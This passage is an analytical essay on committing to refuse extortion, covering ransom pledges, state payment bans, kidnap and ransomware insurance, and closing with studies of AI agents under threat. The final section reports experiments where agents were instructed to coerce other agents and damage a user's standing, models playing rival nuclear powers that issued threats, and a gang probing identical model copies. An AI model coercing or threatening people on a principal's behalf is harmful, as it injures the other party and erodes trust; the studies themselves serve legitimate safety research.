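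Since then the members have added little to the promise in public. The 2024 summit produced guidance for victims but no pledge as forceful as the previous year's, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In the Counter Ransomware Initiative's *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025), 74 members recommitted themselves to helping one another withstand attacks, sharing information and denying criminals a safe haven. The initiative had 76 members by its October 2026 summit, but Pérez-Alonso (2026) reports in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* that the summit, unlike earlier ones, ended without a published joint statement. No one appears to have published a count of how often members' institutions have paid ransoms since 2023, which makes the pledge as hard to check as the G8's.

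### Bans in North Carolina and Florida

Two American states have gone beyond pledges and banned their public bodies from paying ransoms. North Carolina was the first, and Florida followed on 1 July 2022, according to *Ransomware*, a note on the new rules by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. North Carolina's ban covers the whole public sector, including courts, schools and the state university. Florida's excludes educational institutions, according to the news site StateScoop.

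The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* describes North Carolina's law, under which an agency under attack must tell the state's technology department at once and may not even communicate with the gang. Rob Main, the state's chief risk officer, said there were no exceptions. A task force that includes the National Guard helps the victim recover. An official told Government Technology that recovery could take weeks, and that having negotiations "off the table" let everyone concentrate on restoring services. The law is a more serious attempt at a commitment to refuse than the international pledge, because it has no exceptions and offers victims help.

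Allan Liska, a ransomware specialist at the company that owns The Record, criticized such laws as "all stick and no carrot", because most small towns can't afford even one full-time security worker and the bans came with no money to hire one. Brett Callow, then at the security firm Emsisoft, argued that gangs have reason to keep attacking states with bans, because other states would pass bans too if the attacks stopped.

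Callow's argument resembles the one about an extorter who punishes a target that will never pay in order to frighten other targets. But there are many ransomware gangs, and a gang that spends a week attacking a county that can't pay does all the work of giving a warning that benefits all its rivals. We should therefore expect gangs to free-ride on one another's warnings, just as charities free-ride on one another's gifts. Callow's point would be stronger if one gang dominated the business, or if attacks took so little effort that gangs didn't bother to choose their targets.

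Liska raised a more awkward problem, which is that a ban could give the gang a second threat. A school might secretly pay the ransom through a firm it had hired to deal with the attack, and record the payment as part of the firm's fee. The gang would then have proof that the school had broken the law, and could demand more money to keep quiet.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether either ban has reduced attacks. Liska had expected gangs to take North Carolina's law as a challenge and was surprised in 2022 not to have seen more attacks there, but that was an impression from the law's first months. He also said that state bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay, which would limit how much a ban could change.

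Even good records could mislead, because both states introduced a duty to report attacks along with the ban. Suppose public bodies suffered 100 attacks a year before the ban and reported half of them, then suffered 70 a year afterwards and reported them all. Attacks would have fallen by 30%, but the official figures would show a 40% rise. A fair test would need a count that doesn't depend on victims coming forward. The lists of victims that gangs post online are one option, but they mostly name organisations that have not paid.

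### The British plan

On 3 December 2026, the British government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by schools, councils, hospitals and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the ban will form part of a National Security Bill. The ban is not yet law, so its effect cannot be measured.

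The plan is weaker than an earlier proposal. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, describes that proposal, under which any victim outside the banned sectors would have had to tell officials before paying, so that officials could block payments that broke sanctions. The new plan drops this requirement. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, but will have to disclose a payment only after making it. The police will learn more about the gangs from these reports, which may also show for the first time how many firms pay, but the reports will not stop payments.

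The government will also tell infrastructure companies privately whether the ban covers them, and for security reasons will not publish a full list. A gang can recognise a hospital, but it may not know whether the law bars a particular software supplier or port operator from paying. Suppose a fifth of a gang's targets are under the ban, and the others pay 30% of the time. If the gang can't tell them apart, its chance of payment falls only from 30% to 24%, which is unlikely to deter it when attacks cost little. The companies under the ban would suffer as many attacks as before and lose the option of paying. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell who is under it, and a government spokesperson did not respond.

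The secrecy may still be worthwhile if hostile states could use a published list to find the country's most important systems. Britain would then be giving up some deterrence against criminals to protect itself from attackers who don't want money. A coalition of AI agents could face the same choice, since publishing what it refuses to ransom would also reveal what it values.

The Cabinet Office promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and respond to attacks. Most of those businesses would remain free to pay ransoms. For hospitals and councils barred from paying, the policy's value will depend heavily on how quickly someone can restore their systems.

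### Making a group's promise hold

All of these promises leave somebody who may still pay, or who pays in practice.

| Promise | Who is meant to refuse | Who can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| United States since 1973 | The federal government | Families, employers, other governments |
| Argentina, early 1970s | The government, and companies on paper | Companies in practice |
| Italy | Families | Families working with the authorities |
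| Counter Ransomware Initiative, 2023 | National government institutions | The same institutions in emergencies, local governments, businesses |
| North Carolina | All public bodies | Businesses |
| Florida | State agencies and local governments | Educational institutions, businesses |
| British plan, 2026 | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | Other businesses |

If threateners can tell the two groups apart, they target those who can still pay. If they can't, they threaten everybody, as in the British example. A coalition of agents would therefore do best to bind all its members to refuse.

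The coalition also has to give members a reason to keep the promise when it hurts them. In the example of the gang that can lock the files of 1,000 members, one at a time, a victim would lose $10 by refusing and $8 by paying, so obeying the coalition's rule costs her $2. The coalition could fine members who pay. If it discovers only one payment in four, the fine has to be more than $8 to outweigh the $2 she saves by paying. Or it could give $3 to each victim who refuses. If the gang attacks 100 members in a year, this costs the coalition $300, or 30 cents a member, while ransoms would have come to $800 and paid for more attacks. The gang receives none of this money, so a compensation fund doesn't make the coalition a richer target. The coalition shouldn't cover the full $10, because members would then have no reason to protect their files.

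Compensation works less well for a shared stake. If the landowner drains the marsh, all 1,000 members lose, so moving money between them doesn't help. The most they can do is decide beforehand to spend the money on restoring another marsh if they refuse and lose this one.

Fines have the drawback that Liska noticed. A member who has secretly paid $8 and faces a $20 fine can be blackmailed for almost $20 more. The coalition could reduce this danger by fining her much less if she confesses promptly, so that the gang's secret loses most of its value. Better still, it could require the other agents' approval before a payment, as Britain once considered, and let them refuse. A public record of everything that leaves the common fund would also let a coalition prove that it had not paid, which the American government could not do in Curtis's case. The record would not reveal payments from members'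 own accounts unless the rule covered those too.

Governments tend to give way in the weeks after a capture, when they know the captive's name and the family is on television. AI agents may feel no such pressure, but the people they act for will, and those people can usually change an agent's instructions. A coalition could slow them down by making any change to its refusal rule take effect only after 60 days. A gang that has given its victim a week to pay then can't profit from a change to the rule. But the landowner's marsh will still be there in three months, so she could set her deadline for then and give the members time to argue over changing the rule.

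## Does ransom insurance push ransoms up?

Governments tend to concede more to kidnappers once they know a captive's name. An insurer has less reason to concede, because it has never met the captive and has many other customers who could be kidnapped next.

Ransom insurance pools money among companies and families that need not share any values. Thousands of them pay premiums, and the money goes to whichever of them suffers a kidnapping or a cyberattack. Insurance therefore comes closer than a religious order or a government to showing the effect of pooling money alone. If insured victims pay larger ransoms than uninsured ones, that supports the view that pooling makes a coalition a richer target, even when its members have different values.

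### How kidnap insurance works

Kidnap-and-ransom insurance began after the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son was kidnapped in 1932, according to *Pirates, kidnappings and ransom* (Henk, 2013), and for years it mainly covered celebrities and their families. The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* reports that by 2018 about three-quarters of Fortune 500 companies paid to cover some of their employees, and that many rich families in countries such as Nigeria and the Philippines buy it too. Kidnappers collect an estimated $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion a year, and insurance plays a part in a minority of these payments.

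Employers must not tell their staff that they have ransom insurance, and the policy usually becomes invalid if anyone confirms that it exists. The reason, according to *Held to ransom* (Shortland, 2019), is that a hostage who knows about a policy may reveal it, while one who doesn't is more likely to keep the employer out of the negotiations. Shortland, who studies the economics of crime at King's College London, has written most of the research on how this market works.

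The family or firm normally raises the ransom itself, and the insurer reimburses it later. *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (Conversable Economist, 2017) quotes a case from Shortland's research that suggests why this helps keep ransoms down. Kidnappers in Mexico seized the owner of a company, demanded $1 million and threatened to mutilate him. The insurer sent a consultant, who told the family that earlier cases in the area had settled for around $100,000. The owner's brother offered $40,000, said the firm was short of cash, and raised the offer in smaller and smaller steps. After 16 days the owner's wife pawned her engagement and wedding rings, which brought the total to $99,814, and the kidnappers accepted.

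Such an odd sum suggests that the family has nothing left to sell. If the insurer had supplied the money in advance, nobody would have needed to pawn the rings, and the kidnappers would have had less reason to believe the money had run out.

Consultants like this one try to have the poorest party negotiate. They advise families never to raise an offer in response to a threat of violence, because the kidnappers would then repeat and escalate the threat. They also aim for a ransom that barely covers the kidnappers' costs. In Yemen, kidnappers demanded $500,000 for an aid worker whose charity had insurance. The charity stalled while a former special forces officer negotiated through tribal elders, and after 36 days the kidnappers released the worker in exchange for a generator for the local sheikh's village.

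### Richer and less careful victims

Ransom insurance may push ransoms up because an insured victim can pay more. Suppose a kidnapping costs a gang $40,000 and the family can raise $100,000. The gang breaks even if it has a 40% chance of collecting that sum. If it knows that the family has a $1 million policy and can demand the whole amount, it needs only a 4% chance. Insurance may also make people less careful because somebody else will bear part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. *The Dark Side of Insurance*, an article on how insurers' practices can increase the risks they cover, uses kidnap insurance as its first example.

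Secrecy reduces the danger but may not remove it. The Economist points out that kidnappers might assume that foreigners in a dangerous area have insurance and then refuse to compromise. That would also endanger foreigners who have none.

Fink and Pingle (2014), in *Kidnap insurance and its impact on kidnapping outcomes*, model when insurance would still be worth having. The kidnapper and the family each act in their own interest, and both know everything relevant, which would include the policy. The family is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a small certain cost to a small chance of a ruinous one. It gains from insurance as long as being insured does not make a kidnapping too much more likely. The family should insure itself fully if insurance has no effect on the risk of kidnapping, but only partially if insurance raises that risk.

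In the model, insurance could also save lives by letting families buy back hostages from kidnappers who are more willing to kill, again provided that the risk of kidnapping does not rise too much. The Economist reports Shortland's estimate that when kidnappers want money, 9% of uninsured hostages die during negotiations, compared with 2% of insured ones. If insurance caused the whole difference, it would reduce deaths unless it made kidnappings more than 4.5 times as common, though even a smaller increase would put many more people through captivity.

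A government can instead limit what a family can pay, as Italy did by freezing families' bank accounts. According to *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019), such limits make kidnapping less frequent but may have unintended effects on how many hostages die.

### Why insurers haggle

Shortland replies that insurers expect to deal with the same kidnappers, or their neighbours, again. If a family pays a large ransom quickly, the news spreads and more people take up kidnapping. The insurers then have to pay for the next victims. They also lose customers, because high premiums and frequent kidnappings drive companies out of the area.

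However, each insurer would like its competitors to do the patient bargaining. Suppose one of them can settle a case today for $150,000, or spend three more weeks and $70,000 on negotiators to settle it for $100,000. Settling today saves it $20,000, but say news of the larger ransom adds $10,000 to each of the next ten ransoms, or $100,000 in total. If 20 insurers share the market equally, the one that settled quickly should expect to pay only $5,000 of that increase. It comes out $15,000 ahead, and the other 19 lose $95,000 between them. A single insurer that covered everyone would have kept negotiating, because it would have to pay the whole increase itself.

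Shortland's *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) argues, following the economist Ronald Coase, that one would expect either a single firm to take over such a market or a government to regulate it. In practice, the solution is a bit of both. About 20 groups of insurers compete to sell kidnap insurance, but all of it is written or reinsured at Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace with common rules for handling cases.

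Those rules would be hard to enforce in court. In Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), Shortland explains that ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a negotiator had overpaid on purpose. But Lloyd's can exclude a syndicate that breaks the rules. Exclusion is a serious punishment because the syndicates share confidential details of past cases, and an insurer can't price its policies properly without them. People who withhold information, or pass it to outsiders, also risk exclusion.

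The G8 governments promised in 2013 not to pay ransoms, but they had no club like the insurers'. The insurers have come closer to making a joint decision, even though they compete with each other and their customers have never met.

### How strong is the evidence from Lloyd's?

According to Shortland, about 98% of insured people kidnapped by criminals come back safely, and most ransoms are in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta reliably returned hostages within a week for around $10,000. One underwriter told The Economist that the price of kidnap insurance had halved in a decade. In Argentina in the 1970s, by contrast, frightened companies paid whatever they had to, and guerrillas eventually collected $60 million for the businessman Jorge Born.

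These figures fit Shortland's account, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to insurance. Insured hostages often work for organisations that have also bought security advice. Insurers struggle to find customers in the places with the most kidnappings, because premiums there are so high. Low ransoms may therefore make insurance available in an area, as well as result from it. The secrecy that protects policyholders also makes it hard for outsiders to check the insurers' success.

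Somali piracy shows that ransoms can still get out of control. The average ransom for a captured ship doubled between 2009 and 2011. Shortland says that a few very large payments set off the boom, and that only a costly military intervention stopped it.

Low ransoms also understate what extorters receive. Shortland describes the insurers' first line of defence as helping customers to avoid kidnapping, which in lawless areas often means paying whoever controls the territory. Companies may do this by using a particular hotel or approved taxi company, or by hiring guards. Insurers' security consultants can make these arrangements last because they can move many companies' business elsewhere if a local strongman breaks his word. These payments are a sensible way to keep people alive, but they are also protection money. A company that pays a warlord $50,000 a year and has no employees kidnapped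 would add nothing to a count of ransoms, even though it is being extorted.

### Paying victims to refuse

Kidnap insurance covers the ransom, which lets an extorter demand more. An insurer can also cover the damage a victim suffers by refusing to pay, and this lowers the ransom an extorter can demand. *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026) models the difference between the two kinds of coverage.

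Suppose hackers have locked a firm's files. Write L for the firm's loss if it refuses to pay, R for what its policy contributes to a ransom, and H for what the policy pays towards the loss if the firm refuses. The highest ransom the firm will pay is

L + R − H.

If the loss is $100,000, cover for the ransom raises this limit and cover for the loss lowers it:

| What the policy covers | Highest ransom the firm will pay |
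|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 |
| $50,000 of the ransom | $150,000 |
| The whole $100,000 loss | $0 |
| The whole loss, and $20,000 of the ransom | $20,000 |

Suppose the hackers could also sell the stolen files for $20,000. If the firm will pay nothing, the hackers sell the files and the insurer owes the firm $100,000. So the insurer does best with the last policy, which pays the hackers just enough that they would rather deal than sell. Hackers who can see the policy demand $20,000, instead of the $100,000 they would demand from an uninsured firm.

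This is a form of refusal commitment, even though the firm has made no promise, because everyone can see that refusing would cost it nothing. As with any such commitment, the hackers have to know about it, which reverses the usual advice to keep policies secret. If policies are hidden, the model has many stable outcomes. Hackers demand what they think the typical policy covers, insurers cover what hackers typically demand, and the ransom can settle anywhere between $20,000 and $100,000.

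Hidden insurance can even leave firms worse off than no insurance. A firm that stands to lose $100,000 but can find only $30,000 in cash can't pay more than that on its own; with insurance, it might pay $60,000. Perdikakis shows that a legal cap on how much of a ransom insurers may cover can prevent this.

The model also casts some doubt on the idea that insurers always want low ransoms. When policies are hidden, a monopoly insurer earns more if ransoms are higher, because firms that fear a bigger loss will pay larger premiums. Shortland would answer that high premiums drive customers away, but in the model every firm buys insurance whatever the ransom. Because the model assumes that hackers attack insured and uninsured firms equally often and that insurance does not make firms careless, it is better evidence about the size of ransoms than about the number of attacks.

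Kidnap insurers can't easily copy this policy, because no payment makes up for a dead hostage. In the formula, H is close to zero for them, so every dollar of visible ransom cover raises the limit by a dollar, and it makes sense to keep the cover secret. The marsh case is somewhere in between. If the 1,000 members had a fund that could be spent only on restoring another marsh after they refused a demand, they would benefit from telling the landowner about it.

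### Why insurers control ransomware less well

Cyber insurers have struggled to coordinate as kidnap insurers do, even though they face some extorters repeatedly and so have reason to haggle. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a RUSI paper by Shortland and two researchers at the London security institute, compares the two markets with the help of 25 specialists. Kidnap insurers had learned to make their customers harder targets, take control of negotiations and stop one another from undermining the market. Cyber insurers had struggled to agree on minimum security standards and had not agreed on how best to negotiate. Strong competition had kept them from creating institutions like those at Lloyd's.

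This is partly because ransoms were once too small to be worth arguing about. When hackers attacked the public utility in Lansing, Michigan, in 2016, it paid a $25,000 ransom, but the whole recovery cost about $2.4 million. Another week of bargaining might have saved a few thousand dollars but added far more to the cost of the disruption. In a talk described in King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware*, Shortland said that insurers at first paid such small ransoms without question to keep businesses running. Each payment may have been reasonable for the insurer that made it, but hackers learned from these payments to ask for more.

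Waiting is also harder for kidnappers than for hackers. A kidnapper has to feed and guard a hostage, and every extra day brings a risk of arrest. Hackers spend almost nothing while they wait, and some have the protection of a state. If they have also stolen files, they can't prove to a victim who pays that they have deleted every copy, whereas a negotiator can ask a kidnapper for proof that a hostage is alive.

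*How Cyber-Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with 65 professionals, who disagreed about whether insured victims were more or less likely to pay. In the paper's model, either side can be right, depending on how badly an attack disrupts the business and whether the hackers have taken sensitive data. RUSI's *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom* (2023) quotes a longer RUSI report, which concluded that insurance was not fuelling ransomware by encouraging victims to pay, but was not making them bargain harder either.

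### Do insured victims pay more?

The best available figures come from the Netherlands. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2022, using police records and the files of a company that helps victims recover. For 382 of the cases with a known outcome, they also knew whether the victim had insurance.

| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
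| Victims | 75 | 307 |
| Share that paid | 44% | 24% |
| Average ransom, if paid | €708,000 | €133,000 |
| Average payment per victim, including those who refused | €312,000 | €32,000 |

On these figures, an attack on an insured victim brought in almost ten times as much as an attack on an uninsured one. But insured victims may differ in other ways. A large company is more likely to buy insurance and can also afford a bigger ransom. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that estimates first whether a victim pays and then how much, adjusting for the victim's revenue and backups, the year, whether the hackers had stolen data, and whether the case came from the police or the recovery company.

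With those adjustments, insurance no longer had a clear effect on whether victims paid. Among victims who paid, those with insurance still paid about 2.8 times as much. News reports have sometimes confused the two results. Computer Weekly, for example, wrote that insured companies pay 2.7 times more frequently, but the study found a difference of about that size in the amounts paid.

The first result is so imprecise that insurance could have cut the odds of payment by two-thirds or nearly doubled them. It may also miss part of insurance's effect, because it compares only victims who made the same choice about hiring the recovery company. Insurers often arrange for their customers to hire such companies, and victims who hired this one paid in 52% of cases, compared with 21% of those known only to the police. If the company makes it easier to pay, the comparison leaves out any payments that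 insurance causes by leading victims to hire it. But victims may also call in experts because the attack is especially bad, which would make them more likely to pay with or without insurance.

The difference in amounts is harder to explain away, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.9 times. Companies with unusually valuable data might both buy insurance and pay more to get the data back, and revenue doesn't measure how valuable data is. But insurance itself could also raise ransoms. Meurs told Computer Weekly that criminals often search a victim's network for its insurance documents and set their demands accordingly. Kidnappers may find it harder to learn of a policy, because an employee who has never heard of it can't reveal it.

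Whether victims paid depended far more on backups than on insurance. Only 11% of those with fully working backups paid, compared with 27% of those with none. A fund that paid for backups would make refusing easier without giving hackers anything to collect.

NL Digital Government reports that 29% of recorded Dutch victims paid in 2024, which is more than in 2023 and close to the 28% that Meurs and colleagues found for 2019 to 2022. In April 2026 the Dutch government again urged victims not to pay, but said it had no plans for now to ban payments, according to Clyde & Co's *Payment of ransom under a cyber insurance policy*.

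Some people would rather stop insurers from covering ransoms. In 2021 the insurer AXA said it would stop writing new policies in France that cover them. Meurs and colleagues doubt that a ban would achieve much, because a victim could pay the ransom with its own money and use its insurance money for everything else. The benefit in Perdikakis's model depends on the insurer paying for the damage only if the victim refuses to pay the ransom. But Meurs and colleagues warn that firms that can't afford the ransom and can't recover without paying it might then go bankrupt.

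### The British rule on terrorist ransoms

Britain bars insurers from covering ransoms paid to terrorists. *UK to prohibit insurance payments to terrorists for ransom* (Duhaime, 2014) described the law, while it was still a bill, as a ban on insurers paying these ransoms. Shortland writes that the law keeps insurers from helping to make such payments. The offence itself concerns what an insurer pays out under its policy.

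Section 42 of the *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015* makes it an offence for an insurer to pay a claim for money or property that has been, or will be, handed over to meet a demand with at least partly terrorist aims. The insurer must know this or have reasonable cause to suspect it. An insurer can therefore break the law by reimbursing an employer for a ransom, even if it never deals with the kidnappers. Section 42 added the offence to the Terrorism Act 2000, in *Part III Terrorist Property* (2000), which also covers company officers who consent to the offence.

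Paying ransoms to terrorists was already illegal in the UK when a new offence barred insurers from reimbursing those payments. According to the *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015), the offence was meant to counter the expectation of reimbursement, because that expectation might make ransoms easier to pay. The Home Secretary also wanted to end "uncertainty" about whether insurers could cover such ransoms, according to the insurance broker Marsh's *Proposed UK Legislation to Prohibit the Reimbursement by Insurers of Ransom Payments* (2014).

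The rule removes the money, but Shortland argues that it also removes the people best at keeping ransoms low. Negotiation then falls to governments, which have no obvious spending limit, want a quick settlement, and have no system for protecting the next government from the effects of a large payment. Shortland blames this for the multimillion-dollar ransoms that terrorists collect.

That is probably part of the explanation. But terrorist groups also tend to hold foreigners from rich countries, have political aims and control territory where they can wait, so their ransoms might be high even if Lloyd's negotiators handled every case. Governments had also reportedly been paying ransoms long before 2015, so the Act can't have started the problem. The Act does show that a rule against using a common fund should specify who will handle the demand instead.

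### Designing a fund that doesn't attract threats

A coalition of AI agents could copy much of what kidnap insurers do. It could keep any ransom fund secret, even from the agents that deal with outsiders, just as employers keep insurance secret from their staff. An agent that has no record of the fund can't reveal it to a hacker who reads its files. Secrecy would be difficult for a coalition that also wants to prove its good behaviour by publishing its accounts. It could disclose the money set aside for recovering after it refuses to pay and hide the rest, but threateners might guess there was more.

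A cap on payouts can deter threats without secrecy. The landowner spends $2,000 preparing her threat and would spend another $500 to carry it out by draining the marsh. If she could collect the members' whole $10,000 fund, she would need a 24% chance of being paid to break even. If the fund may never pay more than $3,000 for any one threat, she needs a 71% chance. With a cap of $2,000, she can't make a profit even if the members always pay. The cap has to be public, and the members must be unable to raise it or add their own money once she has made the threat.

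Hard bargaining could achieve something similar without a fixed limit. Once the landowner has spent the $2,000 on preparations, she would rather accept $1,000 than spend another $500 draining the marsh for nothing. If she expects the members' negotiator to hold her to $1,000, she has no reason to start. But this wouldn't work if she had handed control of her sluice gates to a program that accepts only the full demand. Kidnappers can seldom bind themselves this way, which may be one reason patience works so well against them.

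The coalition would also need to know what others had paid. If twenty coalitions each had their own fund, any of them could save itself trouble by settling quickly, which would embolden threateners against the other nineteen. They could agree to share a private record of every demand and payment, and cut off any coalition that overpaid or hid a case. This works at Lloyd's because an insurer can't do business without the others' information. For it to work among AI coalitions, a coalition that was cut off would have to lose something equally valuable.

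## How AI agents respond to threats

AI agents may respond to threats quite differently from people, who get tired, frightened and attached to particular captives. Researchers have begun to test how AI agents respond. Most current agents run on large language models, which learn to write and reason from huge amounts of text. The responses of these agents depend heavily on their model and instructions.

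### Threats over a meeting

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents arrange a one-hour meeting for two team leaders. Each agent saw only its own user's calendar. The researchers wrote 50 pairs of calendars in which each user's favourite slot clashed with something important for the other, and only one slot was acceptable to both. The first agent scored 1 for its user's favourite slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for one that clashed with something important to its user or for no meeting.

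In some runs, both agents had instructions to negotiate honestly. In others, the first agent had instructions to use coercion and could damage the standing of the other agent or that agent's user.

| | Honest negotiation | Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| First user's favourite slot | 2.7% | 53.5% |
| Slot acceptable to the first user | 96.8% | 1.8% |
| Costly slot or no meeting | 0.5% | 44.7% |
| First agent's average score | 0.511 | 0.544 |

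An agent that used coercion got its user's favourite slot about twenty times as often, but failed talks cancelled out most of the gain. The second user did much worse. On the same scale, she scores 0 both when her agent gives in and when there is no meeting, so the two users' combined score falls from about 1 to about 0.55.

An agent that could have had 0.5 by compromising needs its target to give in more than half the time for coercion to pay. Whether this happened depended on the model running the target:

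| Target | Gave up the slot | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 26% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79% | 20% |

An agent that knew these figures would raise its average score to about 0.67 by coercing the GPT and Gemma agents and negotiating honestly with Claude. Claude's users would also be better off, because they would get a compromise instead of no meeting. Claude's stubbornness did not protect them in the experiment because the coercing agents did not know about it, much as a secret commitment to refuse does not deter the landowner.

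The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of threats. Smith and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent could only argue for its favourite slot and hold out for it. That agent won the slot in 36% of runs, and 35% ended without a meeting, so much of what coercion achieved may have come from refusing to concede. Two of the six models in the coercing role, both versions of Claude, made threats in only 21 of 4,461 runs across the whole study. The coercing agents also had instructions never to concede, and a mistake in the set-up cut their talks off after eight messages instead of twelve, so some of the failed talks might otherwise have ended in a deal.

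The landowner is also in a better position than an agent that needs a meeting. If the charities refuse to pay, she loses what she spent on the threat but no deal, so her break-even probability can be far below one half. In the rest of the study, where the target was usually reviewing the other agent's work, threats had smaller and less consistent effects than arguments or false claims.

A coalition's agents would also need to tell threats apart from honest offers and warnings. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming study by Julia Karbing and two coauthors on how language models distinguish threats from offers.

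### Models that never concede

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or carried out a nuclear strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

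The players kept threatening each other even though they never conceded. This doesn't refute the idea that refusal deters extortion, because a player in this game could gain territory by force whether or not its rival gave in. The models also had no way to bind themselves or to prove what they would do. Twenty-one games between imaginary superpowers are weak evidence of how often an agent would give in to extortion to save a marsh.

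Payne's results on deadlines may carry over better to extortion, since extorters usually set deadlines. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four, but it won six of the eight that had one, often by escalating suddenly. A coalition that tested its agents only in conversations without deadlines could misjudge how they would respond to a real demand.

In early trials of a surrogate goal, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to harmful ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas unless the target ends its advertising campaign. The researchers suggest that truly pointless threats are rare in the text models learn from, since people who make strange threats usually have some reason to think they will work.

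The researchers rewrote the instructions so that the models gave in to some harmful threats and ignored pointless ones. The rates at which their agents gave in therefore don't measure how often agents would do so without such instructions. They do suggest that a principal can change an agent's response a great deal with a few sentences. This helps a coalition that wants its agents to refuse threats, but leaves it at risk if it forgets to tell them.

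### Teaching an agent to care about burnt money

A surrogate goal gives a threatener something harmless to threaten instead of what the principal values. It works as intended only if the agent gives in to threats against the surrogate exactly as often as it would to the original threats. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can do this, using burnt money as the surrogate.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants David, a restaurant owner, to pay for a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat.

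The researchers compared four methods:

- They explained surrogate goals in the instructions and told the model to adopt one.
- They fine-tuned a model, meaning that they trained it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted.
- They split the task into three steps. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version.
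- They used the same three steps with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model that made the final decision saw no mention of burnt money or surrogate goals. If it had, it might have realised that refusing would not harm its user, and given in less often.

To measure success, the researchers put each scenario to a model 20 times and counted how often it gave in. If it gave in to the threat of rumours 12 times without a surrogate goal, and to the threat of burnt money 10 times with one, the rates are 0.6 and 0.5, and the squared difference is 0.01. They averaged the squared differences over all the scenarios and corrected for chance variation in the samples. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about three percentage points.

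Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method came close, and simple instructions did much worse. This ranking held across the language models tested, although GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting. Its refusals left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left the responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

An agent that always cared about burnt money would be a nuisance. For example, it might campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. The researchers therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by 1% to 5%, and fine-tuning by about 9%. Simple instructions changed them by a little over 5% if the model could reason before answering and by more than 10% if it couldn't. Fine-tuning and the three-step method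 did little or no harm to scores on tests of general ability, but simple instructions made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, mainly because it refused more questions.

The researchers favour the three-step method because its side effects are small. It may also be easier to show to outsiders, because a threatener can read the instructions for each step but can't tell a fine-tuned model's disposition by inspecting the model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which is now very old, in April 2024, so the methods might rank differently on newer models.

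However, the agent's responses to the two kinds of threat have to match very closely. With Clifton's numbers, the landowner gains 5 from a payment and loses 2 by draining the marsh or 1.9 by burning money instead. If the agent gives in to 30% of threats against the marsh, she expects to gain 0.1 from making one. If it gives in to only 27% of threats to burn money, she expects to lose about 0.04 by making one, so she threatens the marsh. The surrogate fails if the second rate is more than about one percentage point below the first. To make up for a gap of three points, the members would have to choose a surrogate that loses her only about 1.7 if she carries it out. That would attract more threats if the agent turned out to give in to both kinds equally often.

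No threatener in this experiment chose between the two kinds of threat, so the experiment can't show whether real threateners would switch to threatening the surrogate. The agents also acted for one user at a time. A coalition would need the same match in every member's agent, or a threatener could look for the agent that still cared more about the marsh.

### When every copy gives the same answer

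A group of people facing extortion will usually include some who pay and some who refuse, but copies of one AI model are less varied. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks such as naming a city. When the researchers rewarded matching answers, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. When they rewarded different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

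Suppose a gang can lock the files of any of 1,000 members. As before, it spends $1 preparing each attack, spends another $1 carrying it out if the member refuses, and demands $8. It has a new message with a 10% chance of persuading a member to pay. If the members are all different and respond independently, the gang expects to lose $1.10 on each one it threatens, so it leaves them alone.

If the agents are identical copies, the gang can try the message on one of them first. Nine times in ten the agent refuses and the gang loses $2. If the agent pays, the gang knows that the other 999 will pay too, and it makes $7,000 in total. Its expected profit is about $698. The test would be profitable even if the message had only a one in 3,500 chance of working.

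The members can prevent this if their agents report every payment immediately and the coalition can change all the copies before the gang sends another threat. The gang would then have to send all 1,000 threats together, and with a 10% chance of success it would lose $1,100 on average. So a coalition of copies needs a fast warning system much more than a varied group does.

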